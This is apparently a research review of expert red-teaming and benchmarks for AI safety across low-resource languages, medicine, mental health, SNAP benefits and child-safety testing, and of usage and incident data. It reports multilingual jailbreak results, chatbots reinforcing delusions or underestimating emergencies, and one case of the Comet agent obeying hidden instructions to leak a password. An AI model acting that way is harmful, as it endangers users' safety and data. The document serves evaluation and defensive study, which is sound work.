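Both exercises relied mainly on existing public benchmarks, but in the second, Kenya's institute wrote ten new tasks about fraud, including phishing and impersonation. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined which institutes did what in all three joint tests. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya, the network's only African member, progressed from labelling replies to designing tasks, but the reports don't document it running a model.

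Adan and colleagues found a similar division in 12 African evaluation projects. African researchers often supplied data, languages and tasks, while institutions elsewhere controlled the computing and decided what counted as harm. A test can therefore include a language whose speakers had little say in the test's purpose. Kenya's institute could write an eleventh fraud task but might have to persuade another institute to run it.

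### Can automated attackers find what a list leaves out?

Several studies have found that automated attackers discover more weaknesses than human red-teamers on standard benchmarks, and at lower cost. Gaikwad argues that companies still need human testers, contrary to what some people conclude from these results, because a benchmark fixes the list of harms in advance. Software can search that list far more thoroughly than a person can, but it won't identify harms missing from it. A program designed to draw out racial stereotypes might try ten thousand wordings without identifying caste as a missing category.

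Gaikwad compares this with cryptography. For about two decades, academics judged a system's security mainly by its mathematics. In 1993, Ross Anderson surveyed fraud at cash machines and found that almost all of it came from faulty software, careless installation and human procedures. Researchers later discovered that they could recover a secret key by timing a computer's calculations or measuring how much current it drew. Automated codebreaking had improved for decades without revealing any of these weaknesses, because it tested only the mathematics.

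Medical testing has had similar gaps. From 1977 to 1993, the US Food and Drug Administration kept women who could become pregnant out of most early drug trials, so researchers learned about doses and side effects mainly from men. Manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood, mostly on light-skinned people. A 2020 study found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white ones.

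The analogies support the claim that a careful test can miss problems it wasn't designed to find, but they give weaker support to Gaikwad's further claim that outsiders have to find the gap. The papers on timing attacks and deliberately induced hardware faults appeared at cryptography's main conferences, so the field was at least partly correcting itself. In medicine, nobody needed an outsider to discover that the trials left out women, because leaving them out was the rule. Researchers had documented the oximeter problem by 2005, but the devices stayed in use, and finding a gap doesn't help much if nobody has to act on it.

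Gaikwad names three results that would count against the argument. An automated attacker with an English-centred list might find local harms as often as local testers do. The harms that English benchmarks miss might be spread randomly across languages and countries. Reports of real incidents could also reach developers equally well from everywhere, which looks unlikely because incident databases rely heavily on English-language news.

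The laptop experiment tests only the second of these, and only in part. Because it translated entries from an existing list, it could show that a model handles a known harm worse in Yoruba, but not that the list omits a harm specific to Yoruba speakers. MM-ART has the same limitation because it covers only seven preset categories. MM-ART also shows how much can be automated once a person has decided which languages to include.

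The Singapore workshops are better evidence for Gaikwad's argument, because people familiar with each country added prejudices that a standard benchmark lacked. But software might do something similar with the right material. For example, a model that reads India's constitution will find caste discrimination mentioned there without help from an Indian sociologist. Lemofouet and colleagues describe ML-Bench, which bases its tests in 14 languages on regional regulations, and CultureGuard, which uses AI models to generate culturally specific safety data that native speakers then check.

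These methods weaken the idea that only local people can extend a list. They don't refute Gaikwad's narrower claim, because the new categories come from documents outside the original list, and someone still has to choose them. Laws also omit a great deal. For example, a regulation is unlikely to mention which painkillers are sold in an Ibadan market, or that people there take them with prescription drugs.

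A direct comparison could settle much of this. Researchers could give a group of local testers and an automated system the same budget, ask both for harms that no existing benchmark covers, and have a second local group judge the results without knowing which came from whom. If the system did as well as the local testers, a developer could reasonably spend less on human testing. Until then, it makes sense to follow Gaikwad's advice and measure how well a test searches its list separately from how quickly the list grows.

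### Whether the gap has narrowed

The gap between low-resource and high-resource languages has narrowed greatly for leading models and well-known harmful requests. MultiJail is a set of 315 harmful requests that researchers first used in 2023, when requests in low-resource languages were about three times as likely as those in high-resource languages to produce harmful content. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) reran MultiJail on 13 models released in 2025 and 2026. For every leading model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the difference between the two groups of languages was within one percentage point. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were slightly safer in the low-resource languages.

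Part of this improvement may be specific to MultiJail, which has been public for years. When Singhania and colleagues tested six older models, the models immediately refused 49% of MultiJail's requests but only 12% of new requests written by the team's own red-teamers. The team suspected that developers had trained or tuned their models against MultiJail. Its requests are also unusually direct, which makes them easier to refuse.

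The three low-resource languages in the new run were Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, each with tens of millions of speakers. Results for West African languages are less reassuring, but they conflict. In Faruna's *LSR* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful prompts in English but only 35% to 55% in Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala. The test used only 14 prompts, so one answer changes a refusal rate by about seven percentage points, and an answer that isn't a refusal may still be harmless.

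*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) found that the older Gemini 2.0 Flash was about equally vulnerable in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. GPT-4o Mini's vulnerability score rose from 0.18 in English to 0.41 in Yoruba. Aya 101 appeared far safer in Yoruba than in English, but only because it understood so little Yoruba.

Where a gap remains, developers may be able to close it without teaching the model a language from scratch. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found that when models fail to refuse a harmful request in a lower-resource language, their internal representations often still mark it as harmful. But training a model to refuse more can also make it refuse harmless requests. Lim and colleagues used one common training method to cut toxic replies in Singlish from 50.5% to 7.4%, but the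 model then refused 69% of harmless prompts. A different combination of methods cut toxic replies to 8.7%, and the model refused only 1% of harmless prompts.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns requests that a model should refuse in any language. But when people ask for everyday advice, a refusal may not help them, and a fluent answer may be wrong. Inuwa-Dutse found in 2025 that OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, when used in Hausa, described toxic local products as safe for people. The finding rests on examples rather than a measured failure rate, but a translated list of forbidden requests would never have uncovered these errors, because asking whether something is safe to eat is not forbidden.

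## Tests in medicine, mental health and other professions, and with vulnerable users

It usually takes someone who knows the subject to catch a dangerous answer to an innocent question. Some people with medical knowledge have begun to run the tests themselves.

### Clinicians as red-teamers

*Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (Chang, Farah and colleagues, 2025) describes a Stanford-led exercise in which 80 clinicians, medical and engineering students, and technical professionals tried to draw bad answers out of ChatGPT with 376 prompts based on real clinical cases. Each prompt went to GPT-3.5, to GPT-4 with and without internet access, and later to GPT-4o. Of the 1,504 responses, 20.1% were inappropriate. The rate was highest for GPT-3.5 (25.8%) and lowest for GPT-4 without internet access (16.5%).

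About half of the bad responses contained factual errors and a third showed bias. Others had problems that a search for falsehoods or slurs would miss. In one case, a psychiatrist phoned an older man about a prescription he hadn't renewed, reached the man's assistant, and asked ChatGPT what to say. GPT-3.5 wrote a warm, encouraging script with nothing untrue in it, but reading it aloud would have broken the patient's confidentiality by revealing his depression medication to the assistant.

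The 20.1% comes from participants who were looking for weak spots, so it isn't an error rate for everyday use. Chang and colleagues also report that 81 prompts got an appropriate response from GPT-3.5 and an inappropriate one from a newer version. The safer reading is that an update doesn't reliably preserve the answers a model used to get right, so a clinic can't assume an old test result applies to a new model. The count doesn't show that the updates damaged the model, because if each version's failures were scattered at random among the prompts, the two GPT-4 versions alone would produce about 88 such cases.

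Many of the published prompts open with the user saying they are a doctor. *MedRiskEval* (2025) criticises this exercise and a similar workshop for taking the expert's perspective. A doctor has a fair chance of noticing a wrong dose, but the patient's daughter probably doesn't.

Software can keep testing a model for longer than 80 people can. In *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025) used an attacking program to alter medical exam questions that a model had already answered correctly, for up to five rounds per question. The program could add, for example, an irrelevant story, a misleading hint or an impossible measurement. A typical model then got 94% of these questions wrong, while the most robust, o4-mini, got 69% wrong.

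A high exam score is therefore poor evidence that a model will be reliable under pressure. But the 94% doesn't measure how often a patient would get a wrong answer. The attacker had several tries, and its most effective alteration reversed what the question asked, which tests exam technique as much as medical safety. The result on 192 more realistic health conversations is harder to dismiss. The six best models failed more than 70% of the time, even though only three of the six kinds of alteration suited these conversations. All of the models tested are now old.

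Nearly all of this work is in English. An exception is *SafeMed-R1* (2026), a Chinese medical model whose developers wrote about 10,000 adversarial questions in Chinese. Most of these imitate misuse, such as requests for a prescription the model has no authority to give. Over two months, 160 physicians from 14 specialties reviewed tasks for the project.

### Errors of omission

A 36-year-old man with asthma is wheezing, and four uses of his inhaler haven't helped. He gives a chatbot his test results, including a slightly raised level of carbon dioxide in his blood. People having an asthma attack usually breathe fast, which lowers their carbon dioxide, so a raised level suggests that he is tiring, and he needs to go to an emergency department.

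This is one of 60 short cases that clinicians wrote for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026). Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York tested OpenAI's consumer health tool within weeks of its launch in January 2026. They asked it to choose how urgently each patient needed care, from staying at home to going to the emergency department. The tool identified this patient's carbon dioxide as an early sign of trouble, but usually advised him to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, citing his ability to speak in full sentences.

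The answer fails because it does not tell the man to go to hospital now. None of the usual risk categories fits it. The man has no bad intentions, and the reply is calm, well informed and free of forbidden content, and even mentions the right warning sign. An emergency physician would notice the missing instruction at once, but a person labelling data for toxicity would not. A red team working from a general list of harms could test this exact case and mark it as a pass.

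ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies, or 52%. Those responses are weak evidence for a general rate because they came from four cases about only two conditions, asthma and a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a further 128 responses about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, the tool made no such error. Pooling the two sets would lower the rate to 17%. The tool apparently recognises textbook emergencies but misses those where the danger lies in how the illness will develop.

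The researchers also varied each case. When they added that family or friends had played down the symptoms, the advice changed in 13% of borderline cases, compared with 3% otherwise. Nearly all the changed answers were still medically acceptable. They found no significant difference by the patient's race or sex, though the test was too small to rule one out.

The best evidence on omissions comes from a benchmark in *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025). It uses 100 real messages in which a doctor asked a specialist for advice, plus 1,000 variants. For each case, the researchers listed actions a doctor might plausibly take, such as ordering a urine culture or starting an antibiotic, and board-certified physicians rated how much good or harm each would do. A model can lose marks by recommending a harmful action or failing to recommend a necessary one.

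Following the models' advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. Specialised clinical tools that look up medical sources did better than general chatbots. All the systems did worse when the researchers changed details that should have made no difference.

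Tests of this quality take a lot of expert time. For the 100 original cases, 29 physicians gave 12,747 ratings of 4,249 possible actions. Finding the omissions specific to other professions would take a similar effort.

Wu and colleagues also compare the models with physicians, which most studies that report failure rates don't do. In a randomised study, 101 American physicians who were not specialists in the subject worked through the same cases and did better with AI than without it. Even with AI, they often left out its good suggestions, and they scored below the leading models working alone. A model that misses something in one case in twenty may still be safer than the help a patient would otherwise get. The error still matters, but a failure rate alone isn't enough to decide whether people should use the tool.

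*IatroBench* (2026) scores omissions directly, from 0 (no harm) to 4 (the worst harm), across 60 scenarios and six models. In most scenarios, GPT-5.2 scored about as well as the best of the other models. But in one about harm reduction (making a risky activity such as drug use less dangerous), it scored 4 while four of the other five models scored 1, a gap that overall averages can hide.

### Crisis, delusion and dependence

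ChatGPT Health displays a banner with a crisis line in some conversations about suicide. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it with a description of a 27-year-old man who had suicidal thoughts and a method in mind. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the description contained only his symptoms, and in none of the 16 when it also included normal blood results. Only four of the study's 14 descriptions of suicidal people ever triggered it. It appeared more reliably for people who had not thought of a method than for those who had, even though having a method in mind signals greater risk. A tester who sent only one message about suicide could therefore have wrongly concluded that the banner always appears or that it never does.

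Harm can also build up over a conversation in which no single reply looks alarming. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) built an automated red team to look for this. One AI model plays a user with one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment) and one of six aims, such as getting agreement with a harmful belief, help with a risky plan or a companion to depend on. It talks to a chatbot for up to ten exchanges and tries to provoke a failure, while another model scores the replies. The researchers ran each of the 30 combinations of vulnerability and aim three times on each of nine chatbots, producing 810 conversations.

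The chatbots behaved worst with users who had symptoms of psychosis or mania, and their behaviour grew more concerning as conversations went on. They did better with simulated users who were psychologically healthy but wanted the same things. The worst results came when ordinary helpfulness made the illness worse. For example, encouraging somebody's new business idea is usually kind, but it is dangerous if the person hasn't slept for three days and is about to put their savings into it.

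Newer models generally did better than their predecessors, except xAI's. On a scale from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful), Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02 and the next best, GPT-5, averaged 3.02. Anthropic's models had played both the user and the judge, so the researchers repeated the test of Claude with GPT-5 in those roles. Claude's score rose to 1.9, still the lowest of the nine models.

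Clinicians' ratings are the natural check on such scores, but clinicians don't agree very well with one another. Twenty-seven clinicians gave 488 ratings of individual exchanges. The correlation was 0.41 between two clinicians rating the same exchange and 0.49 between a clinician and the AI judge. Weilnhammer and colleagues reasonably conclude that the judge is at least as reliable as another clinician, but that is a low standard because clinicians agree so little.

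More specific questions seem to help raters agree. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with three clinicians rating each conversation. They checked for particular behaviours, such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts and whether it gave a suitable crisis resource. Their agreement was 0.77 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and an AI judge's agreement with their consensus was 0.81. These figures use a different statistic from the correlations above, so the two can be compared only roughly. The study tested whether the scoring was consistent and did not rank the chatbots by safety. The clinicians worked for Spring Health, a mental health company whose staff built the test, and they had mixed views of how realistic the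 simulated users were.

Developers also consult clinicians. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work with more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors, who wrote model answers, gave advice and rated more than 1,800 responses to difficult conversations. Compared with GPT-4o, an updated GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesired responses on psychosis, mania and similar symptoms, 42% fewer on emotional reliance and 52% fewer on suicide and self-harm. These are relative figures, so they don't show how many undesired responses remained.

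The clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of ratings. If about half of the responses were undesirable, two people guessing would agree half the time, so agreement beyond chance would be roughly 0.4 to 0.5 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. On OpenAI's automated test of psychosis, mania and related conversations, the share of replies that met its standards rose from 27% to 92%. This improvement is much larger than the one the clinicians saw, but the automated test used different conversations and compared the update with an earlier GPT-5. OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard tests for later models.

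Some people use a chatbot as a therapist for months. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues, 2026) approximates this by simulating courses of therapy for alcohol use disorder, with six AI therapists, 15 patient characters and 369 sessions. Each simulated patient has a score for states such as hopelessness, which changes in response to what the AI therapist says. Some of the AI therapists endorsed patients' delusions or failed to calm a suicidal patient.

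Steenstra and colleagues argue that human red-teamers can't detect slow psychological harm because they are only acting, and nothing the chatbot says will really make them worse. The same objection applies to their own simulated patients, whose hopelessness is a number that another AI model updates and may not rise and fall as a real person's would. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) points out that most simulated patients are also too helpful, giving clinical information whenever a chatbot asks. Real patients may hide the thing that matters most, so the paper's test includes guarded simulated patients.

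Several tests in little more than a year have examined how chatbots respond to delusions. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) used 12-step conversations and found that every model it tested could reinforce a delusion. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) argues that earlier research had neglected people in the prodromal phase, the period before a first psychotic episode. Users at this stage may seem merely intense or preoccupied, so a chatbot has fewer signs to recognise, and the stakes are higher because treatment can still prevent the episode.

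Other groups get much less attention, even within mental health. Weilnhammer and colleagues' five vulnerabilities don't include eating disorders, although a chatbot has already given calorie-counting advice, harmless for most adults, to patients with these disorders.

Old age also changes what counts as a good answer. *Large language models for late-life depression* scored 90 responses each from ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese chatbot Doubao. It found major safety errors in 5.6% of ChatGPT's responses, 10% of Gemini's and 16.7% of Doubao's. In the 30 cases that called for a crisis response, ChatGPT gave a complete one 12 times, Gemini eight times and Doubao four. Thirty cases per chatbot are too few to rank the three precisely, but enough to show that even ChatGPT's crisis responses were usually incomplete.

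### Food stamps and other public benefits

A woman who has just lost her job asks a chatbot whether she can get food stamps through the American programme SNAP with $10,000 in the bank. In 37 states and the District of Columbia, most applicants no longer face a savings limit. An answer that she may be ineligible still sounds right, because the federal limit is $3,000 for most households. If she lives in a place that has dropped the limit and believes that answer, she won't apply.

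The user isn't trying to misuse anything, and everything in the answer is defensible. A welfare adviser would notice that it leaves out the state rules, which decide her case. A general red team would probably file the exchange under "misinformation" at best, and then pass it because the federal limit is real.

The company Propel, which builds tools for people on benefits, asked 44 models this question in August and September 2025. Propel's *AI Models Are Getting Dramatically Better at Complex Policy Questions* reports that models from early 2024, such as GPT-3.5, tended to discourage the user. GPT-5 and the other leading models explained that the answer depended on the state and named the 13 states that still had a limit. This is progress on a mistake that could have left people without food, but it's only one question, which Propel chose because it knew the answer was tricky.

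Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) is far broader, with 459 realistic SNAP questions from all 50 states, Guam and the Virgin Islands. SNAP specialists checked the list of points a reliable answer should include, about six or seven for each question. On 12 October 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored highest, with 76.9% of these points, so its answers missed one or two on average.

The scoring doesn't weight criteria by severity, although some missed points would hurt nobody. For example, one question asks how long unused benefits stay on a card in Missouri after a household stops qualifying. Its criteria include a warning about theft, which is useful but less important than the date the benefits expire. The scoring is also slightly too strict. In a check of about 120 decisions, the AI judge failed 15 points that the specialists had passed and passed seven that they had failed.

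The Missouri question shows why some errors are hard to fix. Federal rules let a state remove unused benefits nine months after each deposit, or only after nine months without a purchase. Someone who uses the card every few weeks can lose money under the first rule but not the second. A model that searched for Missouri's rule answered that the state follows the first but doesn't publish this. It sensibly told the user to assume the stricter rule. A less careful model could easily have given the rule that most states have long used. Specialists found that models generally struggled most where the answer depends on local office procedures that aren't online.

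In the June results, the models met 28% of the criteria on average when they had to answer at once, 33% with web search alone, and 53% when they could ask the user questions first. In mental health, by contrast, behaviour gets worse over successive turns. A red team that tests only single messages will therefore overlook dangers in mental health and overstate them where conversation improves the answers.

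In benefits advice too, newer and generally more capable models do not always score higher. Claude Opus 5.5 scored about six points below Claude Opus 5, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored ten points below GPT-5.6 Sol.

A chatbot can also advise the caseworker instead of the client. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) wrote 770 difficult multiple-choice questions about SNAP to measure how a chatbot's suggestions affect caseworkers' accuracy. This is a better test for offices that keep a trained person in charge. A correct suggestion doesn't guarantee a correct decision, as the physicians who ignored good suggestions showed.

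Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that the Open Data Institute in Britain ran more than 22,000 prompts about public services, such as how to apply for Universal Credit. The institute found that popular models were unreliable on health, taxes and benefits. American states are already introducing chatbots to answer questions about Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026). Advocates told Axios that they saw little evidence of safeguards.

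Lawyers' own tools can make a similar mistake. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) tested research tools that search statutes before they answer. One question was whether states may recover overpaid SNAP benefits by deducting them from a person's unemployment benefits. One answer for Alaska was yes. It cited real provisions on recovering improper payments, but none of them authorised the deduction. The citations would reassure a claimant, and probably a hurried lawyer too. To find the error, someone has to read the statute and know that a power to recover one kind of debt doesn't cover another.

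### Child sexual abuse material and the limits of the law

In most fields, a red team can prove that a safeguard fails by getting the forbidden output. But producing or keeping child sexual abuse material can be illegal even in testing, and more money and testers won't remove this legal obstacle.

In July 2026, the Tech Coalition, a group of technology companies that works against online child sexual exploitation, published *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI*. The guidance advises companies to bring in child-safety specialists and legal experts to decide which risks they can test directly. For the rest, testers use lawful proxies, which are legal content or scenarios similar enough to the illegal ones to give some idea of how the safeguards would respond. The group wants these tests to cover several languages, images as well as text, and multi-step conversations,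 because offenders change their methods.

A system may produce illegal material even when nobody is seeking it. The guidance therefore tells companies to agree beforehand on how staff will respond and who they will report to. Reports go to the relevant authority, which in the United States is the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). The Technology Coalition has also written a standard form identifying the material as the result of a test. Without that information, investigators could waste time looking for a suspect or a child to rescue.

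A model may pass every lawful proxy test and still fail the real one, or the reverse, and checking how well the two match would require running the test that the law forbids. The guidance acknowledges that legal constraints limit what testing can reveal, and calls on policymakers to allow clearly defined safety testing. Until they do, a university group without specialist lawyers would be unwise to attempt this work, and most of it will stay inside companies, where the public cannot judge how much it covers.

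The guidance also warns against reading too much into the number of failures a company reports. Five hundred harmful outputs is a failure rate of 50% in 1,000 attempts but 0.005% in ten million. A company that tests harder will usually find more failures, so ranking companies by raw totals would penalize the careful ones. This argument is correct, though it also serves technology companies' interests. Companies could mostly solve the problem by publishing the number of attempts and a general description of their methods alongside the failures.

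All this concerns adults who use AI to abuse children. Testing whether a chatbot gives good answers to a lonely 13-year-old is a separate issue and faces far fewer legal obstacles.

### Where expert tests exist

The table lists the main tests and whether each was red teaming or a benchmark. "Not searched" means that nobody thoroughly searched the literature on that setting for this table, so the entry isn't evidence that tests are missing. Companies, regulators and charities may also have unpublished tests. A dash marks an unspecified detail.

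| Setting | Published expert test | Size | Language | Models tested | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, questions from clinicians | Chang and colleagues (Stanford-led), red teaming | 80 participants, 376 prompts | English | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o | March 2025 |
| Medicine, altered exam questions and health conversations | Pan and colleagues (Munich-led), automated red teaming | 100 exam questions per model, 192 conversations | Mainly English | 15 models | August 2025 |
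| Medicine, specialist consultations | Wu and colleagues (Stanford and Harvard), benchmark | 100 cases, 1,000 variants | English | 45 models, 4 clinical tools | December 2025, since extended |
| Medical urgency | Ramaswamy and colleagues (Mount Sinai), fixed stress test | 60 cases, 960 responses | English | ChatGPT Health | February 2026 |
| Mental health, five vulnerabilities | Weilnhammer and colleagues (London-led), automated red teaming | 810 conversations | English | 9 chatbots | February 2026 |
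| Suicide risk | Bentley and colleagues (Spring Health), benchmark | 90 conversations | English | GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro | February 2026 |
| Therapy for alcohol use disorder | Steenstra and colleagues (Northeastern-led), automated red teaming | 369 sessions | English | 6 agents, including ChatGPT and Character.AI | February 2026 |
| Mental health, developer's panel | OpenAI, clinician ratings | Over 170 clinicians, 1,800 responses | – | GPT-4o, GPT-5 | October 2025 |
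| Older people with depression | *Large language models for late-life depression*, benchmark; not searched further | 90 responses per chatbot | – | ChatGPT, Gemini, Doubao | – |
| Food stamps (US) | Vals AI, benchmark | 459 questions | English | 50 models by October | June 2026, since extended |
| Public services (UK) | Open Data Institute, reported by Computer Weekly, large set of prompts | Over 22,000 prompts | English | Popular models | Early 2026 |
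| Law | *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, benchmark; not searched further | – | English | Legal research tools | March 2026 |
| Child sexual abuse material | Industry guidance from the Technology Coalition; tests not searched | – | – | – | July 2026 |
| Credit and insurance, education, immigration, emergency dispatch, farming advice, humanitarian aid | Not searched | – | – | – | – |
| Children and teenagers as users, disabled people, survivors of domestic abuse, people with eating disorders | Not searched | – | – | – | – |

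Medicine and mental health have both had red teaming and benchmarks that clinicians designed or checked, and both have tests of models from the past year. But each field has gaps in coverage. Doctors have written many of the medical prompts from a doctor's point of view, and most of the tests are in English. The mental health tests concentrate on suicide, psychosis and mania. That priority is defensible because mistakes there can kill, but eating disorders can also be fatal and get less attention.

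Public benefits are arguably the most neglected of the settings with enough evidence to judge. SNAP alone pays out about $95 billion a year, its users have little money to absorb a mistake, and states are introducing chatbots now. The published tests are recent and useful, but nearly all the detailed ones concern this one American programme. They also use fixed questions. None has a trained adviser question a chatbot as a frightened or confused claimant would, changing approach when an answer seems doubtful. The SNAP benchmark also barely covers some groups. Only six questions in its published test set are about citizenship and immigration status, and the models met about half of the criteria on those.

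That verdict is moderately firm, but a single large private testing programme for benefits advice, which a state agency or a developer could have, would change it. Older people's mental health also looks thinly tested, but this is closer to a suspicion because it rests on only one known study and no proper search. The evidence supports no verdict on emergency dispatch, disabled users or the other unsearched settings.

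## What usage data and incident records show about untested settings

Companies' usage studies and incident databases help show which gaps in testing matter most. The studies analyze conversations to estimate how many people use chatbots for a given purpose, and the databases record some of what has gone wrong.

### What people ask chatbots about

A company with hundreds of millions of users can't have staff read every conversation, so it uses an AI model to analyse them. For OpenAI's main study of ChatGPT, which Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues published in September 2025, software stripped personal details from about 1.1 million conversations. A model then sorted a message from each into one of 24 categories. Anthropic similarly uses Claude to summarise conversations and group related ones, and staff see only the groups.

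Anthropic (2026) studies how people use Claude in a series of reports called the Economic Index. Claude answers set questions about anonymised transcripts, such as whether the user wanted help with work, study or personal life. The March edition (Anthropic, 2026) covers 5 to 12 February, so it would largely miss the April rush to file US taxes. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) samples often enough to show how use changes by the hour.

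In the ChatGPT study, about 10% of messages asked for tutoring or teaching. Health, fitness, beauty and self-care made up 5.7%, and relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9%. The mix is different for Claude, where Anthropic put coding at 36% of use and education at 12.4% in September 2025. In an earlier Anthropic study, people sought emotional support, personal advice or companionship in 2.9% of conversations.

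OpenAI's 24 categories of chatbot use don't include legal or financial advice. A tenant's question about an eviction notice would probably be counted as a request for specific information or how-to advice, along with questions about football scores and blocked drains. The best-known figures on chatbot use therefore can't show how many people ask about evictions, debts or benefits, and any attempt to weight tests by use will have the same gap.

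These shares also date from 2025, and people's habits are changing. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) followed individual users and found that they began with a narrow set of tasks and later brought more sensitive topics, including health and mental health. It treats this as a possible sign of growing trust. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) also found a shift towards personal and reflective conversations. Its users may not be typical, because it used WildChat, a collection of chats from people who agreed to share them in return for free access. Still, the 2025 figures probably understate how much people now rely on chatbots for personal advice.

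In the Australian study, tutoring and health conversations were the longest among the most frequent topics, averaging 3.13 turns, followed by relationships and personal reflection at 2.96. The tests in which chatbots' behavior deteriorated with vulnerable users ran for ten or twelve exchanges, so they may describe a minority of real conversations. Even so, a person who talks to a chatbot all night is more worrying than one who asks a single minor health question.

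Emotional use is particularly hard to count. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, checked its automatic labels against human ones. On 194 conversations, the labels for work, coursework and personal use agreed well with the human ones (a chance-corrected score of 0.82 out of 1). The labels for what the user was trying to do scored only 0.55. When the software labeled someone as expressing themselves, rather than asking for information or getting a task done, it was right about 35% of the time. A published share for emotional conversations could therefore be far off even with a very large sample.

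### Counting people in crisis

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It gave the same figure for signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07% for possible signs of psychosis or mania.

ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people a week. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* makes the same conversion and gets 560,000 people for psychosis or mania. Multiplying these figures by 52 would overstate the yearly total, because many of the same people will return each week.

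OpenAI called such conversations extremely rare, and as a percentage they are. A developer that picked 1,000 users at random and checked how ChatGPT had responded to them would expect to find one or two with signs of suicidal planning. To find 100, it would have to pick about 67,000. Testing in proportion to use would therefore include very few people from a group larger than the population of many cities, so a developer has to look for these users deliberately.

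The estimate is rough, and OpenAI warned that small changes in how it measures rare conversations can change the numbers a great deal. If the software wrongly flagged one ordinary user in 1,000, those mistakes would account for 0.10 of the 0.15 percentage points, or two-thirds of the 1.2 million people. The software will also miss people who hide their intentions or describe them indirectly. But even a third of OpenAI's estimate would be 400,000 people a week.

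No comparable estimate exists for people who got a wrong answer about a benefit or a tenancy. Software can detect despair in what a user writes, but a user who believes a wrong answer about food stamps will probably write nothing that reveals the error.

### How incident databases are built

Incident databases track harm instead of use. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes the two best-known public ones. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from the public about alleged harms or near misses involving an AI system. Most contributors submit an article they come across, though some set up keyword alerts or use translation software to find cases in other languages. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which takes groups of articles about the same event from a news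 platform.

The OECD's monitor then checks whether each event qualifies. The OECD record *Agent AI Causes Data Breach by Leaking Sensitive User Information* (2026), for example, describes how the browsing agent Comet followed hidden instructions and leaked a user's one-time password. An AI model wrote the summary, and the record briefly explains why the event qualifies.

A third collection, AIAAIC, includes wider controversies such as job losses and misleading marketing. It held 1,009 incidents and 411 broader issues in September 2024, according to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025).

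In all three, "incident" is an awkward unit. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), the AI Incident Database's founding paper, explains that many reports can share one incident number. Its example is incident 3, the Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes, which killed 346 people. In a simple tally, those crashes count the same as one offensive chatbot reply.

*From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found that, contrary to the founding paper's prediction, the number of reports on an incident doesn't show how much interest it attracted, because one prolific contributor often submits many of the reports. One contributor said they stopped looking for articles when new ones added nothing or when they ran out of time.

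### Whose harms get recorded

News-based records are heavily skewed towards the United States. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) counted incidents in AIAAIC by country and found 424 in the United States (46.9%), 59 in the United Kingdom (6.5%) and 53 in China (5.9%). Per person, the United States had roughly thirty times as many recorded incidents as China. Americans may well have been more exposed to AI failures, but China has so much AI that exposure is unlikely to explain a gap this large. Language is a likelier explanation, since *From Incidents to Insights* found that the media reports in the AI Incident Database are almost all in English.

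*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that companies disclose to American investors. It warns that incident databases also overrepresent large English-speaking AI companies and miss incidents that the media don't report.

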